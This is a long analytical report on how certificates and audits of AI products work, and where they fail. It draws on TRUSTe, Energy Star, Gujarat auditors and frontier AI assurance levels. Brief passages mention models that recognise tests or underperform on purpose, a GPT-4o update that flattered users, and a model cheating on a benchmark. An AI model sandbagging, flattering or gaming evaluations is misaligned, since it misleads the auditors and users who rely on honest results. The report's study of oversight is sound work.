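Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived from the same rule that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy applicants get it more often than untrustworthy ones. At least one well-known certificate failed this test, even though it seems very easy to pass.

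### A seal that marked worse websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed privacy seals from private certifiers. Edelman, who served on the advisory board of the company SiteAdvisor, checked the seals against its data on about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware.

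TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, had certified 924 of the sites. By SiteAdvisor's measures, 50 of these (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less if it had one. The difference persisted when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to be untrustworthy.

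TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. In a blog post defending its process, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change something first. Both accounts could be true, since a site can improve and still be worse than most. The two organisations also measured different things. TRUSTe's rules were about privacy and didn't limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could send its users far too many and still keep the seal. Edelman's figures are therefore better evidence that the seal misled visitors than that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules, because visitors seem to have read the seal as a general sign of good practice.

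A rival seal from BBBOnLine did better. Of its 287 sites, 3 (1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail, which made certification slow. It had issued 631 certificates when Edelman checked, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe's membership also got worse as it grew. All 28 of its members in January 1998 were trustworthy by Edelman's measure, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were not. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse sites could then exploit because users were slow to notice the change. The same could happen with a new AI certificate, so a clean record among its first few holders would be weak evidence about later ones.

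### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, invented four companies and applied for Energy Star, the American government's label for energy-efficient products. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), they submitted 20 fictitious products. The programme certified 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

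A petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator was among the products that passed. Officials said probably nobody had read its description, because its energy figures were plausible enough to pass the automated system. A computer monitor got its label within 30 minutes. An air cleaner also passed, although the picture on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it.

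The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. It rejected a light bulb and a fan because officials checked with the outside body. For the air cleaner, officials accepted an email saying that it met the safety standard. The fourth product was one of the three that got no answer. Outside verification therefore worked when officials contacted the verifier, though two rejections are a small sample.

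The audit shows that a dishonest company could get the label for almost nothing, so Spence's condition failed. It doesn't show how many real Energy Star products were inefficient, because most manufacturers may have been honest and GAO didn't examine the checks on products already in shops. Energy Star was already planning independent laboratory tests before certification for most product categories. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the program revised its certification process after the audit.

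### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

A mark may convey little even without fraud or carelessness. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that in a range of markets a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

In an extreme case, buyers can learn almost nothing from a certificate. Suppose AI tutors are worth anything from nothing to £10,000 to a school, spread evenly, and only their makers know how good each one is. A sole certifier offers a certificate to any maker who pays just under £5,000, and reveals only that the maker paid. If schools assume that a tutor without a certificate is worthless, practically every maker has to buy one. Schools then pay £5,000, the average value, for any certified tutor, and the certifier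 collects nearly all of it. Schools would have paid the same average price without the certifier.

*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz 2026) models a seller who has only a rough idea of the product's quality, which is closer to the position of an AI developer. The certifier can reveal what the seller believes by offering several certificates at different prices and letting buyers see which one the seller chose. It can also test the product and discover things that nobody knew. Celik and Strausz find that a profit-seeking monopoly certifier fully reveals the seller's beliefs but restricts the new information from tests, even when testing costs it nothing. If a cheap certificate came with a revealing test, confident sellers would be tempted to buy it because they expect to do well, so the certifier would have to charge them less for the expensive certificate. In one of their worked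 examples, the certifier provides no test information.

These mathematical models describe a single certifier that maximises profit, but an education department that charges fees to cover its costs has different aims. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But the certifiers in the model report honestly, and the critics of competing verifiers fear that real ones won't. The most useful lesson for governments is to require certifiers to test products and publish the results, because a certifier may profit from doing neither.

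### How people read labels on AI

Several experiments have tested whether a label makes people trust an AI system more. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about imagined systems for uses such as hiring, medical diagnosis and music recommendations. A label increased people's trust and willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, people found labels more reassuring about privacy and data protection than about how well a system performed.

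de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the largest, a label raised ratings of a fictional system's competence by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, they found no clear difference between high and low stakes. People who had seen a labelled system also had less confidence in the competence of an unlabelled one, so a certificate could cost a safe product customers if its maker never applied.

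The most worrying result came from the second experiment, where a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI increased trust more than a plain label did, although the list contained no measurement of the system. The systems in all of these studies were imaginary and didn't differ in safety, so the results show that labels can persuade people but not that they lead people to trust the right systems. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites two other studies that found no effect on trust, one from 2008 on labels in general and one from 2024 on AI certification labels.

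A certificate's wording may matter less than its presentation. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) found that the choice between those two words made little difference to people's attitudes, except that "trustworthy" made them more likely to think the AI cared about their wellbeing. That is a good reason to keep "trustworthy" off a certificate for a chatbot that children use.

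Changing what people think of a system may not change how they use it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery made people trust the system slightly less and consider it less objective, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A poor grade on an AI tutor might therefore influence a school's decision to buy it but do little to protect a pupil already using it.

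### Evidence from cybersecurity labels

Singapore has a graded security label for internet-connected devices such as routers and cameras. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore explains in *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* that the label was introduced because manufacturers didn't make security information readily available and consumers couldn't choose the more secure devices, which is Akerlof's problem. The label has four levels. A device at Level 1 meets basic requirements such as unique default passwords and software updates, according to the agency's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) For Consumers*. Finland's authorities recognise only Levels 3 and 4, so a buyer who doesn't notice the level on the label could easily overrate the device.

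There is little evidence on how the labels affect what people in Singapore buy. Most of the consumers quoted in SUTD's *3 Singapore smart home hub, Wi-Fi router brands carry new cyber-security label* (2020) cared more about reliability and ease of use than about security. The best experiment comes from Australia, where the government tested a four-level label modelled partly on Singapore's. Breckenridge, McCormick and colleagues (2022), in *Stay Smart*, asked 5,943 people to choose between smart devices that varied in price, features and security label. Some saw the graded label, with one to four shields. Others saw a label with the date when the maker's guaranteed security updates would end, either as plain text or with an icon.

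Labels made people 13 to 19 percentage points more likely to choose a device. The graded label had the largest effect, but many people misread it. Among participants, 49% thought that one shield meant poor security, when it meant that the device met the baseline. Another misreading, shared by 56%, was that four shields meant four times as much security as one, and 14% believed that a labelled device could never be hacked. People understood the date labels better, though a third mistook the date for the end of an extended warranty.

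Some devices had a date on the label that had already passed. People were no more likely to choose such a device with the plain text label than one without a label, but they were 4 points more likely to choose it with the icon, even though the passed date was a reason to avoid it. The effects would probably be smaller in a shop, because the participants weren't spending their own money and saw few other details about each device. The misunderstandings could well be just as common there, because shoppers have less time to read.

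### Choosing between a mark, a grade and a report

The designers of an AI certificate can choose between four main forms, or combine them:

| Form | What it conveys | How people may misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail mark | The product met a minimum requirement | As approval of everything about the product |
| Grade | Which of several levels the product reached | As a measurement, so that level 4 seems twice as safe as level 2 |
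| Scoped statement | What the assessor examined, for which version, users and uses | As covering similar uses that the assessor didn't examine |
| Published results | Error rates and the conditions of the test | As a league table, even when the differences are due to chance |

A pass-or-fail mark is quick to read but hides differences between the products that pass. If the limit for harmful replies is one in 1,000, an AI tutor that barely meets it gets the same mark as one a hundred times safer, and the mark gives neither maker a reason to improve further. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that pass-or-fail marks are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose their own tests, and that a public authority could make the market work better by raising the standard.

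Grades give makers a reason to go beyond the minimum. They make most sense when each level requires a different kind of check, such as a review of documents for the first and testing by an outside laboratory for the second. A single grade that averages privacy, filtering and teaching quality would be much less useful, because an AI tutor with weak filtering could still get a good grade if its privacy were excellent.

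A statement of what the maths tutor's certificate covers might read: "Version 3.2, ages 11 to 14, English only; no harmful replies in 3,000 test messages; not tested for teaching quality." Singapore has a similar disclaimer that an accredited firm's test describes a system only on the day of the test. Such statements give far more information than a shield or a tick, but many buyers won't read them.

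Published results let experts check the certifier's judgement and let buyers apply a stricter limit of their own. They can also mislead. If one AI tutor gives two harmful replies in 3,000 and another gives four, a league table would put the first well ahead, although chance alone would often produce that difference between two equally safe products.

For an AI tutor, the best choice seems to be a pass-or-fail mark with a short statement of what the certificate covers and a link to the full results in the public register. A busy head teacher could see the age range and main exclusions without opening a report, and the staff who buy software for a group of schools could compare the error rates. The certifier could display the mark from its own website so that it disappears when the certificate lapses. This would help because the Australian experiment suggests that people respond to a familiar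 icon even when the date beside it has passed.

### Whether a mark needs official backing

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that even an accurate mark will be commercially weak unless it affects procurement, insurance, investment or regulation. Its main example is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data. No law made SOC 2 compulsory, but companies had to get an independent security report to sell to large corporate customers once those customers began to demand one. The paper also rated ten AI governance instruments and found that only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, was a strong market signal.

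This is persuasive for business software, which professional buyers choose, but less clearly true of consumer products. A mark can be commercially valuable simply because the public believes it. Hundreds of websites paid for TRUSTe's seal year after year though no rule required it, and they could measure its effect on sales by showing it to only some visitors.

A larger problem is that official backing makes a certificate more valuable to everyone who can get it, including makers of unsafe products. In the earlier example, makers of unsafe tutors had no reason to apply for a certificate worth £50,000. If schools could buy only certified tutors, the certificate might be worth £100,000. With a 30% chance of passing, these makers could then expect £30,000 from an application that cost £20,000, so they would apply. If the test cut their chance to 10%, they could expect only £10,000, and they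 wouldn't apply. Energy Star had this kind of backing in 2010. Federal agencies generally had to buy products that carried its label or met a related federal standard, and the government had set aside nearly $300 million for rebates on efficient appliances. Real companies contacted two of the invented firms, hoping to buy from them.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* calls for independent verification, so it doesn't recommend backing a label as weak as that one. But its plan to tighten the requirements over time would be risky for an officially backed scheme, because the rewards could attract unsafe products while the tests were still easy to pass. A government would do better to submit some deliberately faulty products to its own scheme, as the American auditors did, and tell schools to rely on the certificate only once the assessors reject nearly all of the faulty products.

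Some kinds of backing also keep a certifier more accurate than others. Insurers, such as the fire insurers who helped start Underwriters Laboratories, have a reason to check a certifier's work because they pay when certified products fail. A purchasing officer who follows a rule to buy certified products usually loses nothing when the certificate is wrong. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes and publishing the complaints they receive, which would give certifiers a reason to be careful even when buyers don't check.

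## Who should assess, who pays and what assessors may see

The threat of a lawsuit makes a certifier more careful, but it may worry more about losing a client. In most industries the company that wants the certificate picks and pays the assessor. An audit firm might earn $1 million a year from an AI developer and expect to keep the contract for four more years. If it reports a serious fault and the developer hires somebody else, the firm loses $4 million. If it overlooks the fault, it might have a 5% chance of being found out and losing $20 million. That is an expected loss of $1 million, so a firm that cared only about money would overlook the fault.

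A rule against fees that depend on the result, like California's, doesn't change this calculation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, that even an honest auditor can be unconsciously biased.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have had to hire an environmental auditor every year since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator, which could strike off an auditor who cheated. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

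Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. They kept the old system at about half of the factories, chosen at random, and made four changes at the rest:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
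- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also rechecked some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system were false passes, and the new system cut that rate by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement came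 from the rules and not from better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

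Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They also warn that the engineers might have started colluding with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

The experiment applies most directly to repeatable AI tests. A second laboratory could send a fresh sample of messages to a frozen version of the maths tutor a week later, and the tutor would not have changed in the meantime, as a factory might. It is harder to back-check an auditor's opinion that a company's plan for dangerous models is adequate, because honest experts may disagree.

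### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Even an independent assessor can miss a serious fault if it doesn't examine the right evidence. In 2010, French authorities discovered that the French company PIP had been making breast implants from industrial silicone. PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to audit its quality system. A patient who sued TÜV argued that it would have discovered the industrial silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the implants or read the company's business records. It had to act only if there was evidence that a product might not comply. National courts disagreed on compensation. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified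 Bodies*, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had so far rejected such claims.

An AI developer could similarly show its assessor a carefully filtered chatbot and sell customers a cheaper one. Assessors should therefore be able to buy the product anonymously and compare it with the version they tested. The PIP case is weaker evidence about who should pay assessors. Nothing in the judgment suggests that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep it as a client, and a government inspector with the same narrow duties could have missed the silicone too.

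The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees to check the 737 MAX, under a programme that Congress had required. After the two crashes, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), they blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, replied that the plane was "compliant and not safe", as Good Morning America reported.

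A panel of outside experts disagreed, calling the FAA's process effective and opposing the dismantling of delegation, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Both sides have a point. Delegation had coexisted with a very good safety record, but it is risky when a design contains something new that only the manufacturer understands, which is the usual situation with a frontier model. Hiring more government experts wouldn't have been enough at the FAA, because managers would also have needed to listen to them.

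People remember PIP and the 737 MAX because they went badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often delegated checking fails. The Gujarat study is better evidence for that because it had a comparison group.

### Which evaluations the state should run

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, nearly all American, to work out who should examine advanced AI. They choose an assessor by considering how critical the audit is and who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do it. An audit is more critical if a failure could badly hurt outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if the auditor must see sensitive information, or if checking the company's claims is expensive. Officials help design aircraft audits, gather the evidence and judge it, while private firms gather and judge the evidence for radio devices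 and officials check the firms.

For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies, or experts they appoint, should run tests that concern critical risks such as those to national security and need deep access to a model. Private firms under public oversight could examine a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks that need only ordinary access. The study excludes finished products, but by its reasoning private laboratories would test the maths tutor, because there are many such products and testing them doesn't require state secrets.

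This is a sensible division of work, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stein and colleagues recorded who carries out audits in each industry, not whether the audits work. They class aviation as an industry with heavy involvement by public bodies, but that didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes. A government could formally follow their advice and still leave the most important judgements to the developer.

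Staffing is another limit. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of people for AI audits. They scaled other regulators' staff numbers to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion. The estimate is very rough, since scaling from medical device regulation gave 100–200 people and scaling from nuclear cybersecurity gave 1,250–2,000. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred people between them working on the safety of frontier AI.

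### The state's own conflicts

Replacing a private assessor with a public one removes the fee but not every conflict of interest, because governments want their AI companies to succeed. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promotes the industry and also runs the AI Security Institute. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose main job is to help American business. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety, until Congress split it up in 1974.

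Governments also use AI systems themselves. A defence ministry that relies on a model may not want another agency to publish the model's faults, and a spy agency may prefer to keep a model's hacking abilities to itself. A regulator that has approved a product will be embarrassed if the product later turns out to be dangerous. A regulator can also come to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise, which is known as regulatory capture, and the House staff described the FAA's relationship with Boeing in those terms.

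A government can reduce these conflicts by separating its testers from the officials who promote or buy AI, and by publishing results that don't help attackers. It could also apply Gujarat's back-checks to its own work by letting private assessors repeat some of its tests.

### What each level of access can show

An assessor with a customer's access can only send messages and read the replies. If the model doesn't produce a working attack on a bank's computers, it may lack the skill, a filter may have stopped it, or the assessor may have asked badly. An assessor who can also test the model without filters and train it further can rule out some of these explanations.

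Full access includes the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. Researchers can then look for signs that the model has recognised a test or is deliberately doing badly, although their methods are still imperfect. This access does not reveal what else the company is doing. The weights behind a well-defended chatbot may be stored on a poorly protected server, and the company may be using a more dangerous model internally. To find out, an assessor needs incident reports, minutes of release decisions, interviews with staff, and records of how the company has used its computing power. If training logs and customer traffic account for only 70% of the company's chips, the assessor should ask what the other 30% were used for.

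Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could conclude | What could still go unnoticed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of one system for a few weeks, with some documents | We found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Skills that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
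| 2 | Deeper access for months, with internal records and staff interviews | The company followed its release rules for this model | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | All models and relevant records, for years | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampered monitoring tools; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware, software and staff by several teams | The company kept an agreed limit even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

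They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected the second level to be feasible by the middle of that year, and the higher levels possibly in 2027 if investment began soon. The fourth is meant for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

The levels would stop readers from treating a clean report after three weeks of testing as equivalent to one based on a year inside the company, which is a common mistake. But they measure how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so a fourth-level audit could establish beyond doubt that a developer is reckless. Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from more audits. The proposal gives its cost figures "with very high uncertainty",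 but at those prices the small maker of a maths tutor could not afford an audit, and its assessor would need a much cheaper procedure.

### Checking without seeing the secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Model weights worth billions of dollars could leak from an auditor's laptop, and the auditor may later work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a small team reads confidential files in a controlled room and reports only its conclusions. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tested a secure computing environment that protects both the developer's confidential material and the auditor's questions, though only on small systems that customers don't use.

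Cryptography can sometimes replace inspection. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Imagine a bank that wants to show that an approved credit model, and not some later replacement, rejected a customer. It first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved model. Software then turns the model's calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications, written as

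C(x, w) = y,

where x is the public information, including the fingerprint, w is the secret model and y is the decision. The bank produces a proof that it knows a w that matches the fingerprint and gives y. The auditor can check the proof without learning w.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a framework for running such audits and tested it on simple models of tabular data and a compact image-recognition network. These models are far smaller than those behind chatbots. Full proofs take a lot of computing, so Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend them for audits on demand, such as when someone disputes a single decision. For a busy service, a company could prove a random sample of its answers. If it proves 1% of them and secretly uses another model for 500 requests, the auditor has a more than 99% chance of catching it.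 For ten requests, the chance is only about 10%.

This technique could catch an AI developer that behaved like PIP, by showing that customers weren't getting the certified model. But it can prove only statements that somebody has defined as a calculation. It could show that a hiring tool's error rates for men and women differ by less than five points on a given set of applicants, but an auditor would still have to judge whether those applicants are typical and whether five points is fair.

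### A clearinghouse to choose and pay the auditors

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a remedy for the conflict over fees in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. Congress would set up a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the paper, exaggerate when they say that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select, because the British and American governments also run tests under voluntary agreements. But the claim is largely true of private audits.

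The proposal adopts two of the four changes made in Gujarat, central assignment and central payment, so it has better evidence than most ideas in this field. But those changes worked as part of a package. If nobody repeats the auditors' tests, a developer could still reward a lenient auditor with a consulting job the following year. The clearinghouse would need money for unannounced back-checks and should pay more to auditors whose findings hold up.

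The weakest part of the plan is that developers would choose whether to pay the fees. If eight developers each paid $1.5 million a year, the clearinghouse could buy a second-level audit of each for about $1 million and have $4 million left for back-checks and accreditation. If three left after harsh reports, it would have only $2.5 million left after auditing the other five. Its managers would then have the same reason to keep clients happy as a private auditor has now. In Gujarat, the law required the audits, and a factory that didn't submit one risked losing its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the factories filed no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the law applied to them.

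Random assignment also achieves little if only two teams in the country can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and many of the best-qualified people own shares in the companies they would examine. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of frontier developers. Keeping the same auditor for two or three years, then requiring a change, might be a reasonable compromise.

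Garcia and Siegel Singh favour federal supervision of private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also answer to the government, so it could face the same pressures. A president who disliked a developer could press its managers to assign that company the harshest auditor. Public rules and a lottery among qualified firms would make such interference easier to spot.

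Congress could solve the funding problem by making the fee compulsory for developers above a certain size. If it won't, federal agencies could refuse to buy frontier models from companies outside the scheme, so that a developer would lose more by leaving than by receiving a bad report. Brundage and colleagues list insurers as another possible source of money, but insurers would have a reason to pay for accurate audits only if their policies covered harm from AI.

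## How long a test result or certificate stays true

Even an assessor with full access and no conflict of interest examines a product only as it is at the time. A month later, an AI maths tutor may answer pupils differently, sometimes even though its maker has done nothing.

A test result usually stops being true because the maker has changed the product. It may have rewritten the instructions that tell the language model how to behave, loosened a filter that blocked too much, or added a feature. Several small additions can together change what kind of product it is. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives an example from a programme in which the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, works through regulatory problems with developers. Workshop participants looked at a weight-loss service from the company Numan that combined a memory of each patient's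 history, test results reviewed by a clinician, and advice tailored to a condition. Each feature carried little risk by itself, but together they made the service look to the participants like a medical device.

The supplier of the underlying model can change the product too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas so freely that the company withdrew the update within days. A tutor that always runs on its supplier's latest version could change overnight too. Makers can often tie a product to a fixed version, but suppliers retire old versions, so this only delays the change.

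A school might then connect the tutor to its pupil records, or upload a textbook with the answers in the back, though the assessor did not test the tutor with either.

A test result can go out of date even when the software stays the same, because the patients or users may change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the alarm was going off too often. The MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* lists new types of patients and new scanners as typical causes of such "drift". Users also grow used to a product. TORTUS, which turns medical consultations into notes, had a precision of 0.989 in real use, and Airlock participants expected doctors to check such reliable notes less carefully over time. They did not measure this, but if it happens, it would undermine any certificate that counts human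 checking as a safeguard.

### Expiry dates, new assessments and agreed changes

The simplest remedy is to give a certificate an expiry date, usually with surveillance visits before then. Management system certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, normally last three years with a yearly audit. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III and up to five for AI in regulated products. Buyers can easily check an expiry date, but software doesn't change on a fixed schedule. If a supplier replaced a product's underlying model twice a year, the model could change eight times before a four-year certificate expired.

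The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a notified body issued the certificate, the maker must tell it about any planned change that could have such an effect. The body then decides whether to repeat the assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. A company that assessed its own hiring tool decides for itself whether a change requires a new assessment. An employer that substantially modifies the tool takes on the maker's duties.

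The rule is sensible but partly circular, because makers have to rerun many of the original tests to learn whether a new language model affects a product's accuracy or robustness. Unless they guess at the effect, the rule reduces makers' paperwork more than their testing.

American law lets a medical device maker get some changes approved in advance. Normally a maker needs new clearance from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022 it has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one and what results it will accept, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without new clearance, provided the device keeps its intended use. For example, a plan might let a maker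 retrain a tool that picks out urgent chest scans on images from a new brand of scanner, as long as the tool still catches at least 92% of urgent cases in a test set that the developers have never trained it on. The EU's definition of a substantial modification similarly excludes changes that the maker planned for in the original assessment.

Continuous monitoring is the only one of these approaches that can detect unannounced changes. The certifier regularly scores a sample of real use and can suspend the certificate if the results are bad. Its drawback is that failures reach users before the certifier finds them.

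### One tutor and two new models

Suppose the maths tutor receives a certificate on 1 January, and its supplier retires the underlying model on 1 April and the replacement on 1 September. One leading developer releases frontier models even more often than this. The supplier gives 60 days' notice of each retirement and makes the next model available for testing immediately. A full outside assessment takes 90 days, so even if the tutor's maker applies on the first day of notice, it goes 30 days without a certificate each time.

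| Rule | Full assessments in the year | Other checks | Days without a certificate | Days certified on a model no outsider has tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year certificate with a retest on 1 July | 1 | 1 visit | 0 | 213 |
| New assessment for every new model | 3 | None | 60 | 0 |
| New assessment after a substantial modification (here, only the second model) | 2 | 2 decisions on whether to reassess | 30 | 153 |
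| Changes agreed in advance | 1 | 2 rounds of tests by the maker | 0 | 275 |
| Continuous monitoring, with a sample every week | 1 | 52 samples | 0 unless suspended | 14 |

The one-year certificate never lapses, but for seven months of the year it describes a version of the tutor that has been replaced. Assessing every model keeps the certificate accurate, but for two months schools must either stop using the tutor or use it without a certificate. If only substantial modifications require a new assessment, the tutor could need anywhere from one assessment to three, depending on whether each of the two changes is judged substantial. In the EU, a maker that assesses its own tutor would avoid the queue, but no outsider would test any of the three models.

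Agreed changes prevent a gap in certification only if the new models pass their tests. If the maker spends ten days testing the second replacement and it fails, the old model has 50 days left. A full assessment of another solution takes 90 days, so the tutor has no certificate for 40 days.

How well monitoring works depends on how many messages the certifier scores. Suppose the scheme tolerates one harmful reply in 1,000 and a tutor's new model gives three. A certifier that scores 1,000 random messages a week, and suspends the certificate when it finds five or more harmful replies, would wrongly suspend a tutor exactly at the limit only about once in five years. But it would take more than five weeks on average to catch the bad model. A tutor that answers ten million messages a year would give about 3,100 harmful replies in that time. With 3,000 messages a week and a threshold of nine harmful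 replies, the average wait drops to under two weeks and the number of harmful replies to about 1,100. However, someone then has to score three times as many messages from children.

### How often approved devices go wrong

The best figures on what happens after approval come from medical devices. Researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA, or about 6%. Some devices were recalled more than once, so there were 182 recalls in total, about 43% of them within a year of clearance. A one-year certificate issued at clearance would still have been in force for roughly 78 of these recalls.

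A recall often means correcting the software rather than removing the device from hospitals, and some of the faults were probably there from the start. These figures therefore show how often an approval proved too optimistic rather than how often a device changed. They also come mostly from scan-reading tools, which tend to change less than a chatbot whose supplier keeps releasing new models.

Nobody has a good count of the changes themselves. An American manufacturer that judges a change to be minor can record its reasoning in its own files without telling the FDA, so public records miss most updates. Permanent withdrawals are also hard to count, because a company can simply stop selling a product. Researchers would need to know which version each hospital was running on which date. It would help if the MHRA made deployed AI devices identifiable, with version control, as Britain's National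 Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has recommended (Robinson, 2026, *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*).

### What the AI Airlock has learned

The Airlock's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, chosen from 51 applications. The most relevant to the tutor was NHS England's Safe Summarisation, which uses a language model to write summaries for patients leaving hospital. Its team drew up a change plan covering new prompts, new reference data, new monitoring settings and a new underlying model. For each kind of change, the plan sets a trigger, the evidence required and a human sign-off.

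The team monitors how often the tool invents facts, whether its summaries are grounded in the patient's record and whether they are complete. The plan blocks any change to the tool that misses a threshold on these same measures. A certifier could easily copy this approach, which would stop a maker from choosing a new test that favours each new model.

Safe Summarisation classifies a change of underlying model as major or minor depending partly on whether the new model belongs to the same family as the old one. But two models being in the same family may not reliably predict whether they behave alike. In peralice's small experiment, mentioning a benchmark greatly reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but not by its immediate predecessor.

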